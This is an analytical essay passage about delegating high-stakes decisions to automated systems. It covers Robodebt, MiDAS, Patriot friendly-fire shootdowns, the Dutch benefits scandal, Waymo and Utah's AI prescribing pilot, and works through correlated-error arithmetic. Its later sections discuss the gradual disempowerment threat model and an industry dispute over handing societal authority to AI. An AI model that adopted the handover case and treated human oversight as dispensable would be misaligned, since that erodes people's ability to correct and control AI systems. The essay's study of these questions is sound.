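The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, protecting the system's reputation and the organisations behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

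One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. This was a serious mistake, and they received much of the early blame, but the panel's designers had given them misleading information about a critical valve.

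Elish chose cases that illustrate the idea well, so they can't show how often it happens. They also don't show that operators are usually blameless. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and the information about the Minab school was not hard to find.

The law can still put the blame on lower-ranking people. According to Just Security's analysis, probably no one could face a war-crimes prosecution over Minab, because that would require proof of intent. The analysis describes dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic charge, but that offence applies only to uniformed service members. An officer who failed to check the label could therefore be court-martialled for dereliction, while the civilian officials who cut the civilian-harm teams and the company that supplied the software could not be charged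 with it.

### When agreeing is the safer choice

Fear of blame can also affect the decision. A radiologist who follows the software and turns out to be wrong can say that its result matched hers, but if she wrongly overrules it, a lawyer can ask why she ignored a correct warning.

Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that the software is wrong about a scan. If both kinds of mistake would do equal harm, overruling the software is better for the patient. But suppose she would get twice as much blame for a mistake made against the software's advice as for one made with it. Her expected blame is then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she agrees and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if she overrules it. She therefore risks less blame by agreeing with an answer she thinks is probably wrong, unless she is more than two-thirds sure that it is wrong.

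Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this difference in blame is real. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had also missed it and 56% if no AI was used. The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a real jury would.

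The pressure to agree with an AI can depend on what it recommends. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found that doctors looked better to mock jurors for accepting an AI's advice when it recommended standard treatment. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice gave them no similar protection. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has most reason to agree when the AI recommends standard treatment, which is usually good advice but could be wrong for an unusual patient.

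Extra time won't remove this incentive. A radiologist with half an hour for each scan still has to decide whether to go on record disagreeing with the software. A hospital could make disagreeing easier by examining her mistakes just as closely when she agreed with the software as when she didn't.

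## What happened when automated systems made the decision

A doctor signed each of Cigna's denials, even if it took only a second. Other organisations have stopped requiring a signature and let software decide alone, or decide unless someone stops it. Their experience helps test the argument that delegating decisions raises the stakes, but the well-documented cases are a biased sample because public inquiries examine scandals, not systems that have paid the right benefits for ten years.

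### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare benefits from people who had supposedly been overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but tax records often showed only what an employer had paid them over a year. The software divided that sum evenly across the fortnights, a step called income averaging. If the average implied an overpayment, the software raised a debt unless the person could show that the figure was wrong.

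Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next six months, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. The software averages her wages over the year's 26 fortnights, so it counts A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she was unemployed and bills her for benefits she was entitled to.

Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only started an inquiry. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked employers for detailed pay records. According to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the official inquiry's overview, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week after the full launch in September 2016. By late January 2017, it had raised debts from averaged income against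 99,404 people, about as many as officers used to review in five years.

Formally, the scheme decided unless the person accused of owing money stopped it. Stopping it could require payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Officials deliberately left their division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact, so the department could have expected most debts to go through unchallenged.

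It also had evidence that the debts would be wrong. In 2014, its staff compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some differences may have been small, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing. Government lawyers also warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law.

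Newspapers were reporting many wrong debts by December 2016, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which the tribunal did not publish. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, cleared the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another misled colleagues preparing the proposal for cabinet.

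In November 2019, two court cases forced the government to stop relying on averaging alone. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people. In June 2026, a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia expects some of those payments to start only in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

*The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating the debts during the online phase. But putting a person back would not have been enough. In a manual version that the department also ran in 2015, staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when people didn't respond. The earlier compliance officers were a useful check because they gathered better evidence.

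### MiDAS in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let its computer system, MiDAS, decide whether people claiming benefits had committed fraud and set their penalties. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases.

Michigan began to recheck its unemployment fraud determinations after federal officials raised concerns. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports the results for cases that the computer had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports the results for cases where staff had played some part, and was published when the agency was about halfway through reviewing those cases.

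| Who made the original finding | Cases rechecked | Fraud findings overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| The computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |

The error rate was much lower where staff were involved, but nobody had assigned the cases at random, and staff may have seen the ones with stronger evidence. Decisions involving staff were still wrong almost half the time. In 72% of the reversed decisions, the agency had originally averaged people's wages, so staff had often worked from the same kind of misleading figure that Robodebt used. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes another fault, in how MiDAS imported data, that often led it to accuse people without having all the relevant information.

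People who appealed usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that appeals upheld only 8% of the fraud findings. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so many could not appeal in time. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that MiDAS also searched claims going back another six years, and that a lawyer for the claimants feared some of those people would have no remedy.

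### What carries over to learning systems

Both systems followed simple rules that people had written and did not learn from data, so they are poor evidence of how accurate a modern AI system would be. A system trained on debts that officers had properly investigated might well have learned that annual income is a bad guide to what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

The lessons that carry over to AI tools are about how organisations behave. Any kind of software can produce accusations faster than people can check them. Whether its software applies a single rule or a model with a billion learned parameters, an agency can treat a failure to reply as an admission, make the accused find the evidence, and correct only the cases that reach a tribunal.

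A learning system's mistakes could also be harder to undo. Robodebt used one simple rule, so lawyers could show that the rule was wrong in principle, and the government could then identify the debts based on it and cancel them together. As Murray and colleagues point out, learned models behave less predictably. If a model wrongly accused thousands of people, each because of a different combination of details, a court that ruled on one case might learn little about the other cases.

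The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert who read Robodebt's rules could have quickly spotted the income averaging. Nobody can find a large neural network's mistakes by reading its parameters alone, so experts would also have to test it on cases where they knew the right answer.

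### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has to intercept ballistic missiles that leave its crew very little time to respond. In semi-automatic mode the crew approves each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. *Patriot Wars*, a 2017 report from the think tank CNAS by a psychologist who first worked on the system in the 1970s, describes the Patriot as an early example of a weapon that could use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

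During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that in a third incident, an American fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft. That matches two aircraft out of 11 targets. The other nine were Iraqi missiles.

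The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" but thought the system had too much autonomy. It concluded that crews should have had a bigger part in choosing targets, SpaceNews reports. An automatic mode makes more sense against missiles, where a minute's delay can be fatal, than when many allied planes are in the air.

But automation was only part of the problem. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board also blamed poor equipment for identifying friendly aircraft, a weakness the board called "not exactly a surprise". At least one of the shootdowns also involved a human decision. Britain's inquiry into the loss of its Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at what the system had classified as an anti-radar missile.

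Crews were badly prepared for that minute. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), they had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted this for operators who take over from a machine only in an emergency. Giving crews a bigger role would have saved lives only if they had also been given practice and better information.

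### A borderline case in the Netherlands

Officials made the decisions in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though it is often cited alongside Robodebt as a case of automated decision-making gone wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) explains that the tax authority used a risk model to score benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and staff checked those with high scores. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, the model learned from data.

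From 2012, the officials treated parents as fraudsters for filling in a form incorrectly or underpaying their share of childcare costs, NL Times (2020) reports. They stopped the allowance without giving reasons, demanded past payments back, and regarded dual nationality as suspicious.

A model that only selects people for checks can still determine who suffers from a harsh rule. Suppose 5% of the families in each of two groups of 10,000 have made a small mistake on a form. The model sends half of the first group and a twentieth of the second for checks, and is no better than chance at picking out the families with mistakes. If officials stop the benefits of every family whose mistake they find, 250 families in the first group will lose them and 25 in the second.

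Many people could have intervened. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part in the scandal, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The scandal is therefore better evidence that human review can fail than that delegating decisions to automated systems is dangerous.

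By one estimate, 26,000 parents were wrongly treated as frauds, but it has been difficult to establish who they were. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on a newspaper investigation that found the finance ministry had paid at least €30,000 each to at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims, a total of at least €600 million.

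### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis constantly make decisions that could kill someone, and so far they appear to make them better than people do. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

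Waymo says its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, or one every 1.5 million miles instead of one every 260,000.

Waymo did the analysis itself, and the figure for human drivers is an estimate. But the difference would disappear only if that estimate were more than five times too high. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles driven by older versions may be a poor guide to how today's cars perform. He also points out that remote staff can help a car in trouble, so people are still involved.

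An automated system that performs well on average can still have a particular weakness. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of a California freeway closed for construction. In another incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. By the end of November, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops.

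Even a company that detects a mistake immediately may not know how to correct it. California acted within a week, but the fault had lasted much longer. Similar incidents had led to a first pause in freeway rides in May. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

### Utah's staged prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. The AI can choose only from a short list of medicines that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

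| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI is a decision aid for the first 100 patients, and after that it makes the prescribing decisions itself. Utah therefore gets some evidence of how well the AI prescribes before anyone relies on it. Australia's government also had early evidence of how well Robodebt worked, but disregarded it.

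The number of patients physicians need to check depends on how much harm an error could do. If they find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could be as high as 0.6%. A 0.6% error rate may be good enough for a cream that patients can stop using if it irritates their skin, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill one patient in 200 if the AI chose wrongly. These limits assume that physicians notice every error, but a physician who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may not look closely at the next one.

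The weekly sample is a weaker check. If the AI's error rate rose to 1% after an update and a physician reviewed 20 prescriptions a week, each week's sample would have only an 18% chance of including an error. On average, the first error would take more than five weeks to appear in a sample.

The pilot has not yet produced results. Even if it goes well, it will provide little evidence about high-stakes decisions, because acne treatments rarely do lasting harm. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state has also added pilots for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

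### Why some errors lasted for years

The cases differ in how quickly errors were discovered, whether people could contest them, whether anyone could undo the harm, and who bore the consequences.

| Case | When errors came to light | How people could contest them | Could anyone undo the harm? | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Within months of the full launch | Online or at a tribunal, often with old payslips | The debts, but not the distress | Recipients, then taxpayers |
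| MiDAS | During appeals and later reviews | On appeal, if they learned of the finding in time | Partly | Claimants, then the state |
| Patriot | Almost at once | They couldn't | No | Aircrew and their families |
| Dutch benefits | After years | In court, with little success | Partly | Parents, then taxpayers |
| Waymo | Usually at once | Through regulators or the courts, afterwards | Not after a death or serious injury | People on the road, and Waymo |
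| Utah pilot | Probably within weeks | By asking a doctor | Usually | Patients, and perhaps Nolla |

Australia's government heard about Robodebt's errors within months but took three years to stop the scheme. It had a reason to ignore the errors, because it expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and a wrongful debt looked like a saving once someone paid it. Waymo, which stopped within days, can lose money, customers and its permit when one of its cars makes a serious mistake. These incentives probably explain much of why Waymo acted faster, though the cases differ in many other ways too.

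Appeals can correct individual cases, but they can reveal a pattern only if the organisation looks for one. An agency that loses 92% of its appeals has strong evidence that something is wrong with its decisions, even though people with good cases may be more likely to appeal. Michigan could have used those results to find the people who had missed the deadline.

Harm can also become harder to reverse with time. Refunding a wrongful debt with interest doesn't give back the years someone spent trying to pay it. Heikkila, writing for Politico, describes a Dutch mother whose ordeal lasted nine years, in which she became depressed and separated from her children's father. When a system has shot down an aircraft, appeals and refunds can't help, so the only useful checks happen before it fires.

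## The argument that delegation raises the stakes

Robodebt and similar cases suggest a general argument against letting software make high-stakes decisions:

1. AI systems make some serious errors that are hard to foresee.
2. When a person makes the decision, that person catches some of them.
3. Delegation removes this check and lets one flaw reach many decisions quickly.
4. Relying on a system's advice beforehand weakens people's ability to take back control.
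5. Cost, competition and a good record push advisory systems into deciding, without anyone openly choosing this.

If all this is true, a flaw does more harm after delegation, even if errors become rarer.

The argument is about the stakes of adopting a system, which differ from the stakes of a single decision. A missed tumour harms a woman equally whether a radiologist or a program missed it, so she should prefer whichever is less likely to miss it. But a hospital that adopts the program settles thousands of later decisions at once. A rough formula gives the harm that a flaw does:

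harm = decisions per day × share the flaw gets wrong × days until someone stops it × harm per error

Suppose a flaw leads to the wrong decision in 1% of cases. An office that decides 1,000 cases a day and takes a week to fix the flaw will harm 70 people. One that decides 10,000 a day and takes three years will harm about 110,000, though the harm to each person is no greater.

### Premise 1: some serious errors are hard to foresee

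People also make serious errors that nobody foresees, and developers can test software in ways nobody could test a doctor. They can run it on 100,000 old cases overnight, change it and run it again. Some of its errors are also consistent. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three AI models 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose answers were already known. All three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Anyone who has measured such a bias can correct for it.

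A test reveals a flaw only if the test cases trigger it. If a flaw appears in one case in 10,000, a test on 1,000 cases has about a 10% chance of triggering it. In a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day, the same flaw will appear about once a day. Knowing about a flaw isn't always enough to fix it. Waymo's cars, for example, kept entering construction zones after the company had made changes.

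The premise is therefore plausible, but it is just as true of people. An unforeseen flaw can spread further in software, however, because it affects everyone who depends on the program rather than just one doctor's patients.

### Premise 2: a person catches some of them

People and AI models often fail on different cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared physicians with several language models on written cases. The models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed. Adding one physician's answers to a model's therefore improved accuracy, even though most of the models did better than the average physician.

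But a doctor who knows the right diagnosis may still miss a model's error, because she may drop her own answer after seeing the model's list, as automation bias would predict. She may also overrule the model when it is right. The premise as stated is almost always true, because nearly anyone will catch some errors. But delegation does more harm only if the people it removes would have prevented more harm than they added. The 2024 meta-analysis found that, on average, people reduced accuracy where the AI alone did better than people alone.

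Defenders of human review can reply that accuracy is the wrong measure, because preventing one fatal dose can outweigh ten wrong overrides that each delay a treatment by a day. The meta-analysis can't show whether people prevent enough serious errors to make up for the minor ones they add, because it didn't weight errors by severity.

### Premise 3: one flaw reaches many decisions

Errors are correlated when one makes others more likely. Suppose someone makes N decisions and gets a share e of them wrong. Let r be the correlation between errors in any two decisions, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the decisions are always right or wrong together. The expected number of errors is N·e, whatever r is. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from that average, is:

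√(N·e(1 − e)·[1 + (N − 1)r])

With 10,000 decisions, even a small correlation makes a large difference.

| Who decides | Error rate | Correlation (r) | Average errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who err independently | 5% | 0 | 500 | 22 |
| People whose errors are slightly correlated | 5% | 0.01 | 500 | 219 |
| People whose errors are as correlated as the system's | 5% | 0.1 | 500 | 690 |
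| An AI system | 2% | 0.1 | 200 | 443 |

Independent people will make between about 435 and 565 errors in almost every batch of 10,000. The system makes 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 443. Since it can't make fewer than zero errors, its results must be skewed. For example, it might make no errors in five batches out of six and 1,200 in the other, which gives about the same average and standard deviation. A hospital that tried such a system on one batch would then have a five-in-six chance of seeing no errors.

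The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that people err independently, which they rarely do. Doctors learn from the same textbooks, and officials follow the same instructions. When Michigan's staff took part in fraud decisions, they often worked from averaged wages, as the computer did. If the correlation between people's errors were only about 0.04, their total would vary as much as the system's. The system's correlation of 0.1 is also illustrative, and a real system's could be much higher or lower. Delegation makes large clusters of errors more likely only if the system's errors are correlated enough to outweigh its lower error rate.

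The spread of errors may also not matter. If each error does the same harm, the system harms 300 fewer people per batch on average, and spreading the errors evenly across batches doesn't help the people harmed.

How errors are spread across batches matters when people can correct only so many at a time. Suppose there is one batch a month, and an error does lasting harm unless a specialist team corrects it within the month. If the team can correct 600 errors a month, it can correct all 500 that people make each month. The system makes no errors for five months and then 1,200 in the sixth, so the team leaves 600 uncorrected. The system therefore does more lasting harm, even though it makes 60% fewer errors over the six months. If the team could correct only 300 a month, the system would do less lasting harm, because over six months the team would leave 900 of the system's errors uncorrected,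 compared with 1,200 of the people's.

One advantage of clustered errors is that someone may notice them. An office that suddenly receives 1,200 complaints about the same problem is more likely to find the cause than one that receives 500 unrelated complaints every month. If the errors share one cause, the office may also be able to fix them together.

### Would several different systems help?

Using AI models from different companies does less to prevent shared errors than an organisation might expect, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar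 mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

Newer studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated answers from the same model had almost identical errors, while errors from different models were less alike but still substantially correlated.

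The figures from these studies can't be used for r in the formula, because they measure whether different models fail on the same question, while r describes whether one system fails on many different cases. The studies do suggest that a second AI is a weaker check on the first than an equally accurate but independent reviewer would be.

People also make the same mistakes, though perhaps less often. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' forecasting errors, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from an earlier paper. The comparison may exaggerate the difference. On Spiro's measure, two forecasters who independently answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. The earlier paper may have measured something else.

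### Being turned down everywhere

Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes how this weakens the protection people get from applying elsewhere. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. All five will refuse only one good applicant in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all use the same model.

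Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used an AI model picked at random from the study's set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably rejected correctly, since firms that judge well should agree about who is unsuitable.

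The best objection to worries about monoculture is in Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026). They point out that if 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job however many algorithms the firms use. Even when firms share an algorithm, the runner-up at one firm can be the first choice at the next, because the top candidate has already been hired. If two firms each hire one of three candidates and the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of ending up jobless, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all outcomes depend on a single ranking.

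This reasoning works when the number of places is fixed, as it is for jobs and would be for donated organs. It doesn't apply to most of the decisions discussed here. If software wrongly clears a woman with breast cancer, no other woman gets a correct diagnosis in her place, and a benefits agency can wrongly accuse any number of people.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single algorithm gives up some of the information that several different ones would provide. They suggest combining several algorithms into one, but doubt whether this is practical. The Colombian result supports their doubt, because a simple vote lost much of the models' combined information.

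### Premise 4: relying on advice makes it harder to take back control

The evidence that AI advice erodes skill is mixed. The Polish colonoscopy study found a decline, but studies in Japan and Norway did not. Some people also learn from the advice. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two field experiments in which 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who had AI help during training were later more accurate both with the AI and without it. In the second experiment, novices who had used AI while diagnosing cases also did better after it was removed.

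He and colleagues think the help worked because it let novices see which features of a scan went with which diagnosis, as worked examples do, rather than giving them a finished answer to copy. In the first experiment, though, help during training led novices to share more errors than help during later diagnosis did. In the second, earlier use of AI reduced shared errors. AI advice can therefore make people more skilled and, depending on when they get it, more likely to make the same errors as one another.

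These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI advice always weakens people. But the participants were beginners with almost everything to learn, so the results are less relevant to an expert who hasn't worked unaided for years and has to take over in an emergency.

A better version of the premise concerns organisations. The twenty reviewers on duty in the earlier example could properly check only 2,880 of the office's 10,000 cases a day. If software made the decisions and the office had to switch it off, more than 7,000 people would join the queue every day. Managers in that position have a strong reason to leave a faulty system running, however skilled the reviewers are. This doesn't apply where a substitute is ready. When California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, human drivers could still use those roads.

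The argument does not need this premise. Even if people can easily take back control, a flaw can affect many decisions before they notice it, though they can then stop it sooner.

### Premise 5: nobody openly chooses to delegate

The more reliable a system is, the more checks it takes to find each error, so a good record makes checking look wasteful. A manager who cuts the checks for that reason may be right if an error means an itchy rash from an acne cream. But the same reasoning will appeal to a manager whose software screens for cancer, particularly if the hospital pays for the checks and the errors harm patients. Shortening the checks from ten minutes to a few seconds has much the same effect as abolishing them, as it did at Cigna.

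*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger version of this argument. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Voters and consumers exert some influence deliberately, but a government also depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, and soldiers can refuse orders. The paper compares a government that no longer needs these contributions to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because its money comes from oil.

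Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people to hand more decisions to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight will fall behind one that lets AI decide faster, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. They think this could end in people permanently losing control over their future, even if nobody wants that and no AI system seizes power or disobeys its designers. They also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

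Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. Their feedback loops only make things worse, while real societies argue, organise and sometimes reverse course. Jedlička cites the historian Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. California's action against Waymo is a small example of people pulling back from a technology, and Utah publicly chose its stages of review for AI prescribing.

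Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted far more joblessness by now if they had known what today's systems could do (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He admitted that he could be wrong if companies run entirely by AI start to beat those run by people.

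Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and push back. They reply that companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence the laws and opinions that might have stopped them. This is possible, but the argument is based on incentives, and nobody has yet observed the whole process.

People are probably least likely to resist the drift towards delegation where the harm from errors is scattered and hard to see. A car that drives into a construction site makes the news, but wrong letters from a benefits agency reach people one at a time, and each recipient may assume that the mistake is theirs alone.

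### The case for full delegation

Suppose software alone would make fatal errors with 200 of 10,000 emergency patients. The hospital lets its doctors overrule the software, and they save 60 of the 200. But they also overrule it wrongly in 160 other cases, and those patients die. As a result, 100 more patients die than if the software had decided alone. If the hospital defends its policy by citing the 60 patients it saved, it must also account for the 160 who died because of it.

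If that is true, keeping the doctors' veto seems hard to justify. The patients would not choose it for themselves, and the risk of a rare cluster of errors doesn't automatically justify it. In the earlier example, people made 500 errors per batch and the system made 200. A government that refused the system because its errors were unpredictable would be accepting 300 extra victims per batch.

Evidence is growing that AI alone can outperform people at some tasks. GPT-4 alone scored far higher on written medical cases than doctors who could consult it, and Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that supporters of delegation use self-driving cars as their main example. They think refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI is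 demonstrably better at preventing deaths.

A nominal check, such as a signature after a second's glance, is even harder to defend, because it protects nobody and falsely reassures patients and managers. Openly delegating the decision would at least make clear that the organisation is responsible for how the system performs.

Someone who wants to keep the check can reply that the organisation should make sure people actually carry it out, instead of abolishing it. That is a good answer if the organisation can find enough people and time, and if those people improve the results. In the ScreenTrustCAD study of breast screening, for example, a radiologist seemed to add a little to what the AI found alone.

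The case for delegation is weakest where nobody can measure whether people or software decide better. Researchers can score a diagnosis or count crashes, but they can't observe whether a detained defendant would have offended if released. Judgement calls, such as how much mercy to show a family that made a mistake on a form, have no right answer, so software can't outperform officials at them until someone decides what it should aim for.

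### The dispute between AI companies

In November 2026, leaders of the largest American AI companies argued in public about how much people should delegate to AI. They mainly discussed superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities.

Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. The article also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, once society had time to adapt. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

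Executives at rival companies had been arguing the opposite, mostly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible". On 30 November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, giving human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

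Amodei replied on the day of Mills's report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task from start to finish. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that more autonomy in tasks such as driving or designing a cancer drug "will save a lot of lives". Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Axios stood by its original report.

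In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argues that one can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Williams also cites writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover.

Other people expect a handover without wanting it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from the Harvard lecture, is named after this expectation. Ball told his audience that people in the industry agree on it because they think it is inevitable, and that he despises the idea. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who said that permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome but that he saw no alternative. One conversation is weak evidence of how common this view is. But if many people who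 build AI share it, they have less reason to look for ways to keep people in charge. That would support the premise that delegation can happen without an open choice.

The executives disagree less about tasks than their language suggests, since all their companies sell products that do more and more work without supervision. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for a car, whose passenger chose the destination, but it is much less clear for the decisions in this field. Working out whether someone owes a benefits agency money is a task with a beginning and an end, but it is also the government using its power over a citizen.

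### Pope Leo XIV's objection

Pope Leo XIV opposes some delegation for reasons that don't depend on error rates. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech on 30 October 2026 to a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, Leo XIV (2026) said that certain decisions must never be delegated. His examples were placing a person on a list of suspects or entering them in a border-control database, which he said risks reducing the person to a piece of data. He said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must always remain subject to human oversight that is "effective, informed, and responsible", as quoted in English in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026). He also urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

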